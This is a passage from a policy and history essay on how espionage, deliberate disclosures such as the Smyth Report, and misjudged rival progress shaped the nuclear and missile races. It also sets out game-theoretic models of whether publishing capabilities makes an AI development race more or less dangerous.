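Ord writes that spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet project one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom Ord draws on, estimates two years, mainly because spies told Moscow about plutonium in March 1943 and the Americans did not make it public until August 1945. This probably overstates how much the spies helped. The Germans and the British had each thought of the plutonium bomb independently, so Soviet physicists might have done so before 1945. Kurchatov also had too few people and too little uranium in 1943 to do much with the idea.

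History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs alone saved the Soviets between six months and two years, but doesn't explain how it was made. In the 1990s, when retired intelligence officers claimed the credit for the bomb, Russian scientists published secret records in response. The scientists agreed that the stolen papers had helped them avoid approaches that would have failed, but said they had still had to solve many problems themselves.

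The historian Michael Gordin questions whether the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything they received, which may have taken as much time as the information saved. He accepts that the information spared them a great deal of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That is a good reason to reject an estimate of zero, but it does not support a large one. A lack of uranium and factories, which stolen drawings could not supply, caused most of the Soviet project's delays after 1945. In May 1945 Khariton and a colleague had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that this find saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which is as long as some estimates of the time saved by all the spying.

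A difference of a year or two in when the Soviets got the bomb could still matter. In 1948, Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the Americans would intervene. He agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter them.

### A deliberate disclosure: the Smyth Report

Within a week of the attack on Hiroshima, the US government published a technical history of the Manhattan Project, which Groves had commissioned from the physicist Henry Smyth. It described how the project had separated uranium isotopes, built reactors and made plutonium, so it disclosed methods as well as capabilities.

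The officials who released the report thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and that the Soviets could easily discover most of the contents anyway. Groves also expected the project's former employees to talk. A published report would show them exactly what they could discuss, and he could prosecute anyone who went further. He had hidden the project from legislators, and he supported publication partly to keep them from getting involved. He feared that uncontrolled leaks might "start a scientific battle which would end up in congress".

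Smyth left out implosion and certain other technical details. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed that sentence from the next version, but Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the deletion alerted them to the problem.

Historians disagree about how much the report helped. Gordin writes that Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of people the project had drafted. Ord says it was of relatively little use to the Soviets, who already knew much of it, and that it mainly confirmed what spies had told them.

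They may have different readers in mind. Kurchatov had already seen most of what was in Smyth's report. But because the Americans had published it, he could give it to a factory engineer in the Urals, which he could not do with stolen documents. Beria's secrecy had kept useful information from most of the people who needed it, and the report gave many of them a version they could discuss openly.

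Gordin also explains why Groves, who was so security-minded, approved the Smyth Report. Groves thought the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical details, while his critics thought an outline of which methods had worked would save a rival more time. Gordin judges the critics "more right than wrong". Neither side knew at the time that spies had already given Moscow many of the details Smyth left out, which it could combine with the report's outline.

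Groves was confident partly because of a second secret. According to Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an organisation Groves controlled had cornered 97% of the world's known uranium. Groves did not realise how common the metal was, because few people had looked for it before the war. In late 1945 he gave Congress and the War Department several forecasts of when another country might have a bomb, ranging from five to twenty years. Scientists with less access to secrets came closer to the actual figure of four years. Szilard told Congress six, and in 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five.

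Groves was right that industry would be the Soviets' main difficulty, and Gordin says that shortages of uranium and machinery did slow them most. But Groves failed to allow for how ruthlessly Stalin would force the economy to provide both. He also seems not to have considered espionage in his estimates, although he knew more about it than most. A front-runner that misjudges what its rival knows will also misjudge its lead, and may plan as if it had more time than it does.

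### Proposals to tell Stalin first

Some people wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, and early the next year he began proposing this idea to the American and British governments. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces parts of his wartime memoranda. In July 1944 he warned that without an agreement on control, the bomb would give its makers only a temporary advantage, which might be outweighed by the "perpetual menace to human security" the bomb created. He thought early consultation among the wartime allies might create enough trust to make an agreement possible.

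By March 1945 Bohr was arguing that safety against secret bomb projects would require universal access to scientific discoveries, with every major industrial and military enterprise open to international control. But the first step could have been small. As Holloway describes it, the Allies could have told Stalin, without explaining how to build a bomb, that they were working on one, that they knew he was too, and that they should discuss what to do about it after the war.

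Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, who sent him to persuade Churchill. Churchill rejected the idea at once because he opposed any public concession by Britain or the United States, above all to the Soviets. In September 1944 the two leaders signed an agreement which said that the suggestion of informing the world "is not accepted" and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Churchill did not know that Soviet intelligence had held the secret for three years, so his fear of giving something away was reasonable on the information he had.

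The argument resumed in April 1945, when Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually. In June the Franck Report, written by a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck, argued that secrecy could not protect the country for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control and set off an arms race. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of the United Nations, which included the Soviet Union. The Interim Committee, which advised Truman on atomic policy, in the end recommended that he tell Stalin about the bomb. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, had opposed this and hoped to use the bomb to put political pressure on Moscow.

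At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman only hinted to Stalin about the atomic bomb. He said that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not call it atomic, and he proposed no talks. Accounts of Stalin's reply differ. Truman remembered him saying that he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, while the British foreign secretary heard only "Thank you". Stalin's interpreter said that he merely nodded.

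Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam recalled Stalin saying, in varying words, that the Soviet project must speed up. If he gave that order in July, a private hint was enough to speed up the project, even without Hiroshima. But all three wrote their accounts later, and Holloway does not find the change in Soviet planning that he would expect. Stalin kept the date for attacking Japan until Hiroshima, then moved it two days earlier because he feared the war would end without him. It is also unclear whether Stalin expected the bombing. Carnegie Quarterly says that Fuchs had reported the plan to use the bomb on Japan, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of it.

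Holloway began his research sympathetic to Bohr but later changed his mind. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him, because his concern was the American monopoly. Stalin might even have taken a frank statement as a threat. Holloway still thinks Truman should have made one, because it might have left less bitterness. After Hiroshima, the American and Soviet governments held no serious discussion of the bomb until United Nations talks began in June 1946, ten months after the Soviet crash programme started.

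### Why the project sped up after Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed an order creating a committee under Beria to direct all atomic work (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945). The order covered mines, factories and a bomb, and required Beria to obtain more foreign intelligence. It also barred every other organisation from demanding information about the work without special permission. This gave Beria the freedom from oversight that Groves had gained by hiding his budget.

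In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the war had killed some 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the west of the country. That June the government ordered copies of both American bombs, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *USSR Council of Ministers Resolution No. 1286-525* (1946). By 1951 more than 600,000 people, many of them prisoners, worked on the project in some way. About half of the workforce looked for uranium or mined it.

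The German invasion explains why Stalin ignored the British report in 1941 and started so small in 1942, but not why the request of May 1945 was modest, since Germany had surrendered by then. Stalin found the money to expand the project that August, although the Soviet Union was no richer than it had been in May.

Distrust of the spies explains more of the delay, since nobody could dismiss a destroyed city as disinformation. But by 1945 Stalin and Beria no longer doubted that an American project existed, as they had read about it for years and had expanded their own. Carnegie Quarterly offers another reason, that neither man had understood how much the bomb would matter in international politics. The intelligence may have contributed to this misjudgment, since one report to Beria predicted that the plutonium bomb would yield the equivalent of 5,000 tons of TNT, and the one dropped on Nagasaki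 yielded about 21,000.

The Soviet bomb project would probably have grown somewhat even without Hiroshima. After the war Stalin also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines, because he expected another major war within twenty or thirty years. But the request for 400 people suggests that the bomb project's growth would have started from a much lower level.

This history offers evidence for both sides of the argument about secrecy. Secrecy failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most after the war, and the leaks from Cairncross and Fuchs support the view that competitors are the first to learn secrets. Yet the stolen knowledge led to only a small programme, and the all-out effort began when the whole world knew about the bomb. That supports the fear that a public milestone will make a rival race harder.

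Hiroshima, however, showed not only that the bomb worked but also that the United States had one and would use it on a city. Stalin expected the Americans to use their monopoly to dictate the peace, though he did not expect them to attack soon. He might have been less alarmed if they had only announced the result of a desert test.

The hydrogen bomb case comes closer to separating the effect of news about a weapon from the effect of its use. Fuchs sent Moscow information about American ideas for the bomb in 1948, and Soviet leaders responded by setting up two groups to study designs. In the summer of 1949 their physicists recommended going ahead. Beria was preoccupied with the first Soviet atomic test and did nothing, and according to Holloway he still did nothing for five months after the test succeeded. At the end of January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would develop a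 hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them around 24 February.

Truman did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, so a statement of intent was enough. But it came from a country that had already used atomic bombs, at a time when the two governments were open enemies. Peierls also writes that Kurchatov started on the hydrogen bomb as soon as the atomic test was over, which would mean the scientists began before Stalin's decrees.

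In November 1952 the Americans tested a hydrogen device that yielded ten megatons, hundreds of times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet officials did not learn how powerful it was and were not certain it was a hydrogen explosion. Holloway finds that they paid it only limited attention.

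## 1942 to 1961: Two races against rivals who were not racing

Twice between 1942 and 1961, the United States rushed to build a weapon because it feared an enemy was ahead, but the enemy had chosen not to hurry. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in 1957, but in 1961 it had only four in place. Both cases count against the assumption that a rival is always racing as hard as it can.

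### Germany decides against a bomb

The German army started a uranium project in September 1939, but while it was winning the war it saw little need for a new weapon. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* dates the army's first serious enquiry to the winter of 1941–42, when a quick victory no longer looked likely and the army asked its scientists when it could expect a bomb. They replied that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and would not be ready soon. The army decided to keep the work at laboratory scale.

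In June 1942 Speer, the armaments minister, met the physicists in search of new weapons. Heisenberg, who led the research, was sceptical about a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Speer's later recollection that production would have taken at least two years even with maximum support. Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead. It cost about 2 billion marks, while the whole wartime uranium project cost about 10 million, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*

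Historians still argue about whether the German physicists tried to make a bomb. Walker (1990) argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that they knowingly worked on a weapons programme. Popp and colleagues reply that a bomb programme never started, because nobody in Germany worked out how a bomb would function, whereas Frisch and Peierls had done so in Britain. They think Germany might just have managed to build a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a coordinated effort by mid-1940. Both sides agree that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

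*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that German leaders also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. American secrecy helped sustain this belief. If the United States had announced its project in 1942, Germany might have reconsidered, although it was short of materials and labour.

### What the Allies learned, and when

On 22 June 1942, the month of Speer's meeting, Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs would be ready. Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany and assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew. Wellerstein writes that they did know much the same, but judged a bomb to be harder to build than the Americans did. Compton's fear was probably sincere, but it also helped him argue for speeding up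 his own programme.

German journals offered better evidence. Flerov had deduced that there was an American project from what American journals stopped printing, but German scientists kept publishing. Some 500 of their papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared during the war, many by people a bomb project could hardly have done without. Peierls studied the early ones in Britain and found no sign of a crash programme. According to Popp and colleagues, Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a book Heisenberg had published on cosmic rays.

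Watson (2018), in *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, makes the stronger claim that British intelligence knew of the German decision by mid-1942 and kept it from the Americans until the end of 1943. He relies mainly on Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist in Berlin who spied for Britain. Watson adds that Reginald Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, noticed that German journals had begun printing fission research they had held back for up to two years. Some British officials allegedly worried that the news would weaken the Allies' resolve to build a bomb.

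The Rosbaud story has little documentary support. Lustig notes in *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* that Britain's secret service refused even to say whether it had a file on Rosbaud. Watson's further suggestion that sharing the news might have prevented the atomic bomb is harder to believe, because American officials could not have ruled out a German deception.

By the end of 1943 there was much more evidence about the German project. British intelligence had concluded that it was going nowhere, since they could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the necessary factories. In January 1944 Groves replied that a German weapon was unlikely, but that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". He wanted an explanation for repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

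Some evidence did suggest that Germany was trying to build atomic weapons. Niels Bohr reached the United States in December 1943 and told Groves's intelligence officer about his 1941 conversation with Heisenberg. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, assumes that Bohr gave the version he wrote down after the war, in which Heisenberg left him with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop them.

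Groves's secrecy about his own project also made it harder to check on Germany's. He feared that showing too much interest in German physics would reveal the American effort and make the Germans redouble theirs. When 140 American bombers attacked the Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943, other bombers struck targets across Europe to disguise the purpose of the raid. In February 1944, more than a year and a half after Germany had decided against a bomb, a Norwegian commando sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water to Germany, and 26 civilians drowned.

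The best evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Goudsmit later stressed that the discovery came eight months before the first American test. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German laboratories, materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

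### Why the American project did not slow

The project's leaders gradually stopped relying on the German threat to justify their work. In February 1944, Stimson told congressional leaders that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he spoke of the race in the past tense, but Congress still approved the money.

Popp and colleagues say the Americans decided to continue because of momentum, having already spent so much by 1944, and because of the war with Japan. Bush had told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would change if they meant to use the bomb on Japan rather than Germany. Wellerstein describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Hitler to building a weapon for first use against a country that had no atomic bomb.

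Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos after it became clear that Germany was not a serious competitor. He later told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) cites an account in which officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told colleagues why he was leaving. But a reader of the essay pointed out that other scientists at Los Alamos had the same information about Germany and stayed. Secrecy may have discouraged some from leaving, but they were also heavily invested in the work.

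Einstein and Szilard later called their part in starting the American project the greatest mistake of their lives, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl. Einstein's part was signing a letter to Roosevelt in 1939. Yet Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to call for an all-out effort in 1942, given how little they knew. Their later regret does not show that they misjudged the evidence at the time. The 1944 decision to continue at full speed is much harder to defend as a response to Germany.

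### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union flew its first successful ICBM in August 1957. On 4 October it used a similar rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. People around the world could pick up its radio signal, and military planners understood that a rocket able to reach orbit could also carry a warhead to another continent.

In November the Gaither Report, which an expert committee had written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The next year the United States created the space agency NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and passed the National Defense Education Act to train more scientists and engineers. Spending on the Apollo programme later peaked at about 0.4% of GDP, roughly the share the Manhattan Project had reached in 1944.

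The American missile programme, however, had begun before Sputnik. The United States tried and failed to fly an ICBM in June 1957, four months before the satellite went up, and succeeded in November 1958. Sputnik added money and urgency to an existing competition. A milestone can therefore speed up a rival that is already working on the same thing, if the rival can still put in more effort.

The satellite proved that Soviet rockets worked, but it didn't show how many missiles the Soviet Union was building. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". American estimates of the future Soviet force peaked in the summer of 1958. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade, according to Belfield, who relies on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear analyst at the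 RAND Corporation. A force of that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground before they could retaliate.

The Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 not to build ICBMs in large numbers. American analysts had also overestimated the number of Soviet bombers a few years earlier, but they had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came.

| Subject | American forecast | What happened |
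|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Compton, June 1942: in use by 1943 | Germany never tried to build one on an industrial scale |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Intelligence consensus: 1953 at the earliest | First test in August 1949 |
| Soviet long-range bombers | Estimates of 1954–57: hundreds | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and 93 ever built |
| Soviet ICBMs | Estimates of 1958: several hundred by 1960–61 | 4 in 1961, against about 40 American ones |

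Sputnik alarmed the Americans because it was an impressive achievement that everyone could see, while the missile estimates alarmed them because the Soviet Union concealed how few missiles it had, leaving American analysts free to assume the worst. To avoid alarming Washington, Khrushchev would have had to keep quiet about the satellite and let foreigners count his missiles. Instead he publicized the satellite and hid the number of missiles, because he wanted the influence of a large missile force without paying for one.

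Ellsberg and a colleague at RAND, both in their late twenties, did not join its generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. By 1961 American reconnaissance satellites were photographing Soviet territory, and a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site. Ellsberg wrote that the new figure undermined years of classified studies and their premise that the Soviet Union was seeking to conquer the world as Hitler had.

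Secrecy in Washington made the mistaken belief in a missile gap harder to correct. The Army and the Navy had doubted the gap, but other officials sidelined them. The government then classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret, so many people who had worked on the problem could not learn that there was no gap. The United States did not slow its missile programme when its estimates of Soviet missiles fell, just as it had carried on with the bomb in 1944.

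Revealing the truth also carried a risk. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, gave a speech signalling that the Americans knew there was no missile gap. Nine days later the Soviet Union tested the most powerful nuclear bomb ever exploded. A bomb that size takes far longer than nine days to prepare, which counts against Belfield's claim that the test was an immediate response to a public humiliation. His suggestion that the speech contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later is more plausible. Once its bluff was exposed, the Soviet Union had a reason to seek a real deterrent, and it had shorter-range missiles that could reach the United States from Cuba.

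### Checking for a race first

Belfield and Ruhl conclude that a government should find out whether a race exists before it joins one. They do not claim that every crash programme is a mistake, but they warn that a mistaken one brings a dangerous technology forward for no benefit, and that experts who feel they are saving the world are poor judges of whether they are making that mistake. In his longer essay, Belfield applies this to AGI, arguing that the people who would build it should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own. He suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where large amounts of computing power are located and who is using them, and what governments spend.

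These signs may be harder to interpret than missile silos. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, the AI expert Missy Cummings warns that a country could easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work. Khrushchev's boasts had a similar effect, and it took satellite photographs to disprove them. The Allies were sure about Germany's nuclear program only after occupying its laboratories. A government that suspects a secret AGI project will probably have to decide what to do with much weaker evidence.

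In a comment on Belfield's essay, Ruhl objected that it showed some hindsight bias. He argued that under deep uncertainty a government should weigh the possible outcomes rather than default to scepticism. In 1942, even a small chance that Hitler would get the bomb first could justify an expensive programme. Popp and colleagues' finding that a German plutonium bomb had been barely possible suggests that the chance was not zero.

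Groves reasoned the same way, but his argument is weaker when applied to AGI. He could treat an unnecessary bomb project mainly as a waste of money. An unnecessary sprint to AGI might itself cause a disaster if developers deployed a system before they knew how to control it. As racing becomes more dangerous, there is more reason to insist on good evidence of a rival's progress before racing, but also more fear that a less careful rival will finish first.

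Another of Belfield's readers objected that he had chosen two cases that fit his argument. Belfield agreed that they did not establish a general pattern and said he meant them as a warning. The Soviet atomic bomb is an obvious counterexample. Houghton describes how the United States dismantled much of its wartime atomic intelligence organisation because officials thought they had years to spare, and the Soviet test then came almost four years before the earliest date they considered probable.

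Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, reject the idea that nuclear rivals mainly react to each other. They cite two classified American histories of the Cold War, finished in 1973 and 1981, which found that responses were slow and followed no single pattern. Harold Brown, a US defence secretary, said of the Soviet Union, "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." When the United States levelled off its missile force, for example, the Soviet Union kept building and overtook it.

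Their evidence is a good reason to doubt that American restraint would have stopped the later Soviet build-up. It does not show that rivals always race, because the Soviet Union held back during the very years when the Americans feared its missiles most, and China kept a small nuclear force for decades. The histories also concern the size of arsenals over many years, so they are weaker evidence of how a government responds to a sudden shock like Sputnik.

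Biological weapons show how hard it can be to convince a rival that there is no race. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up its biological weapons, and it destroyed them. The United States and the Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning such weapons, but Soviet leaders wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat. Partly for that reason, Belfield writes, they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. An American official who took the treaty as proof that the Soviet Union had stopped would also have been wrong.

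## 2013 to 2026: Theories of how information changes a race

The effect of news about a rival's progress is hard to isolate in history, because the news that prompted Stalin and Eisenhower to act arrived during a war or a diplomatic struggle. Game theorists try to isolate it by describing a simplified race, working out what each competitor would do if it knew more or less about the others, and comparing the risk of disaster.

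*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of a race to build AI, found that the race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. This seemed to favour secrecy. The paper described the result as an information hazard, Bostrom's term for true information whose spread raises expected harm. Later researchers kept much of the model's set-up, but several found races that are more dangerous when teams know less about their rivals.

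### The rules of the race

In the model, each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

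A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by doing this, as long as the strongest stays careful. If μ is 10, giving up all precautions seldom changes who wins.

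Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more than letting a rival win, so the team expects to gain εse/μ. It also expects to lose ε/n from the extra danger in cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

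If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', weak teams take more risks than strong ones. A weak team will probably lose, so the extra danger of its own AI seldom matters to it. With two teams, the gain and loss from taking more risk balance at s = x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the divisor is 1 + e(n − 1).

If all teams know each other's capability, their choices depend on the capability gap Δ between the top two. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its own below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would equal its safety level, so the most it could expect from overtaking is just under s − Δ. If it holds back, it expects (1 − e)s. Holding back is at least as good as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is large enough to allow it.

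In all three equilibria, the most capable team wins. The same team would win if everyone took full precautions, so skipping them makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it.

### Two worked cases

If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2 and no information, μ/(en) is 2/2 = 1, so both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is 0.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half its capability. When two teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, the higher one averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%.

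If capabilities are public, the leader is completely safe only when its lead is at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races. In the rest, its safety level equals its lead. The average risk across all races is 42%.

These averages hide large differences between races. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If these are private, the stronger team expects to win and sets its safety at 0.9. If both teams know how close they are, it sets its safety at 0.1, so the risk is 90% instead of 10%. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, publication lowers the risk. The stronger team would take a 40% risk without knowing its rival's capability, but takes none once it knows that its rival is far behind.

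Halving both numbers, to e = 0.5 and μ = 1, leaves the risk at 0 without information and at 42% with public information. The 42% doesn't change because the leader's safety is Δ/e, and the gaps shrink in the same proportion as the enmity. But with private information the risk rises to 56%, so publishing capabilities is now safer than keeping them secret.

The private risk rises because each team's safety is now x/1.5. Capabilities have halved, but the divisor has fallen only from 2 to 1.5. Lower enmity makes winning less valuable, which should make the teams more careful. It also brings their scores closer together, since a team's score is half its capability when e = 1 and only a third when e = 0.5. A small cut in safety therefore raises a team's chance of winning by more than it would at e = 1, which offsets some of the benefit of lower enmity.

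The same formulas give these risks for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

As skill matters more (as μ rises), private information becomes safer than public information even at the lower level of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when capabilities are private, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. With two teams, the chance of that falls as 1/μ². When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ.

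More competitors usually mean more danger. With five teams instead of two, the risks at e = 1 and μ = 2 are 60%, 67% and 67%. The exception is a race with private information in which skill matters a great deal, because extra teams make a weak winner less likely.

### Ignorance of one's own capability

The column with no information has the lowest risks, but it is not a simple case for secrecy, because in it a team does not know even its own capability. An organisation knows its staff and budget, but Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI researchers did not know how hard AI was or which approaches would lead to it, so they could not tell how capable they were of building it.

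Such teams are careful because each thinks it has an average chance of winning. No team knows whether it is weak and has little to lose, or whether a rival is just behind it.

Once a laboratory has tested its own systems and knows roughly what they can do, it cannot return to the no-information case by keeping quiet. Its choice is then between the last two columns, private information if it stays silent and public information if it discloses. Which is better depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when both are low and to keep it secret when either is higher. They added that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

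### When a small lead is not enough to win

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They study two states, and write k for a state's capability minus its safety. The first state's chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

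where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how surely a small advantage wins it. If one state leads by 0.1, it wins 52.5% of the time at m = 1, 64.6% at m = 6 and 99.3% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

Decisiveness is higher when researchers are improving a technology they already understand than when they have to search widely for an idea that works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a government could not tell how much closer more spending would bring it to a bomb. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race had become more decisive.

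They find that ignorance of one's own capability is still at least as safe as private information. But public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public and private information are equally risky at about m = 6. Below that, publishing capabilities makes the race safer.

Publication has two opposing effects, like those in the pairs of teams above. It leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they discover they are close. The decisiveness of the race determines which effect is larger. When two states know they are almost level and the race is highly decisive, a tiny cut in safety can settle it. If luck plays a larger part, the same cut gains little, so both states quickly become more careful.

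As decisiveness falls, the risk drops faster with public information than with private information. States that know only their own capability respond less to the change. A weak state does not know whether its rival is just ahead or far ahead, so it keeps taking risks even when they help it less. Luck also lets the weak state win more often, and its AI is the more dangerous one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing state may have run dangerous tests during the race. If the loser's precautions count too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. With no information and the greatest enmity, a state that would choose less than complete safety when only the winner's precautions count chooses half as much safety when both states' precautions count equally.

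Emery-Xu and colleagues advise making capabilities public while a technology is new and its progress uncertain, and keeping them private in the final stages. It is hard to know which stage a race has reached. In 2023 they thought that transformative AI was probably decades away, which would favour disclosure. Developers who have since become surer of what produces progress are in a more decisive race, where the same model favours privacy. Announcing a milestone shows how capable one developer is, but it can also change the stage of the race by showing everyone that a particular approach works. The model leaves out this second effect because it assumes that all sides know m from the start.

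Their historical evidence is thin. They offer one case for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. The American missile build-up represents private information and a large gap, while the space race after Sputnik represents public information and a small gap. South Africa's hidden nuclear weapons programme, which provoked no race, represents private information and a small gap. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty represents public information and a large gap, because states that know they are far behind mostly accept it. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they cannot test it. In the first two, the United States also responded mainly by building more missiles and giving its satellite programme higher priority, whereas the model concerns states with fixed budgets that trade safety for speed.

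### Rivals that are behind

In both models, publicity is most dangerous when the competitors are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a different result by modeling the race over time. Two states gain technical knowledge at uncertain rates, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy either a powerful version or a weaker one that it understands well enough to use more safely.

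The laggard waits if enmity is moderate, or if it is too far behind to win even by cutting corners. The danger then rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky version, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those who are neck and neck may not cheat if they are likely enough to be caught, but those slightly further back can win only by cheating.

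On this account, the danger of an announcement depends on what a rival learns about its position. A rival may become reckless if it learns that it is behind but still has a chance of winning, and may give up if it learns that it is hopelessly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues take a related point from a 2019 model of contests by Kostas Bimpikis and co-authors, in which competitors who learn that they are far behind may concede. Hiding a large lead can therefore keep a weak rival in the race, because the rival does not know how far behind it is.

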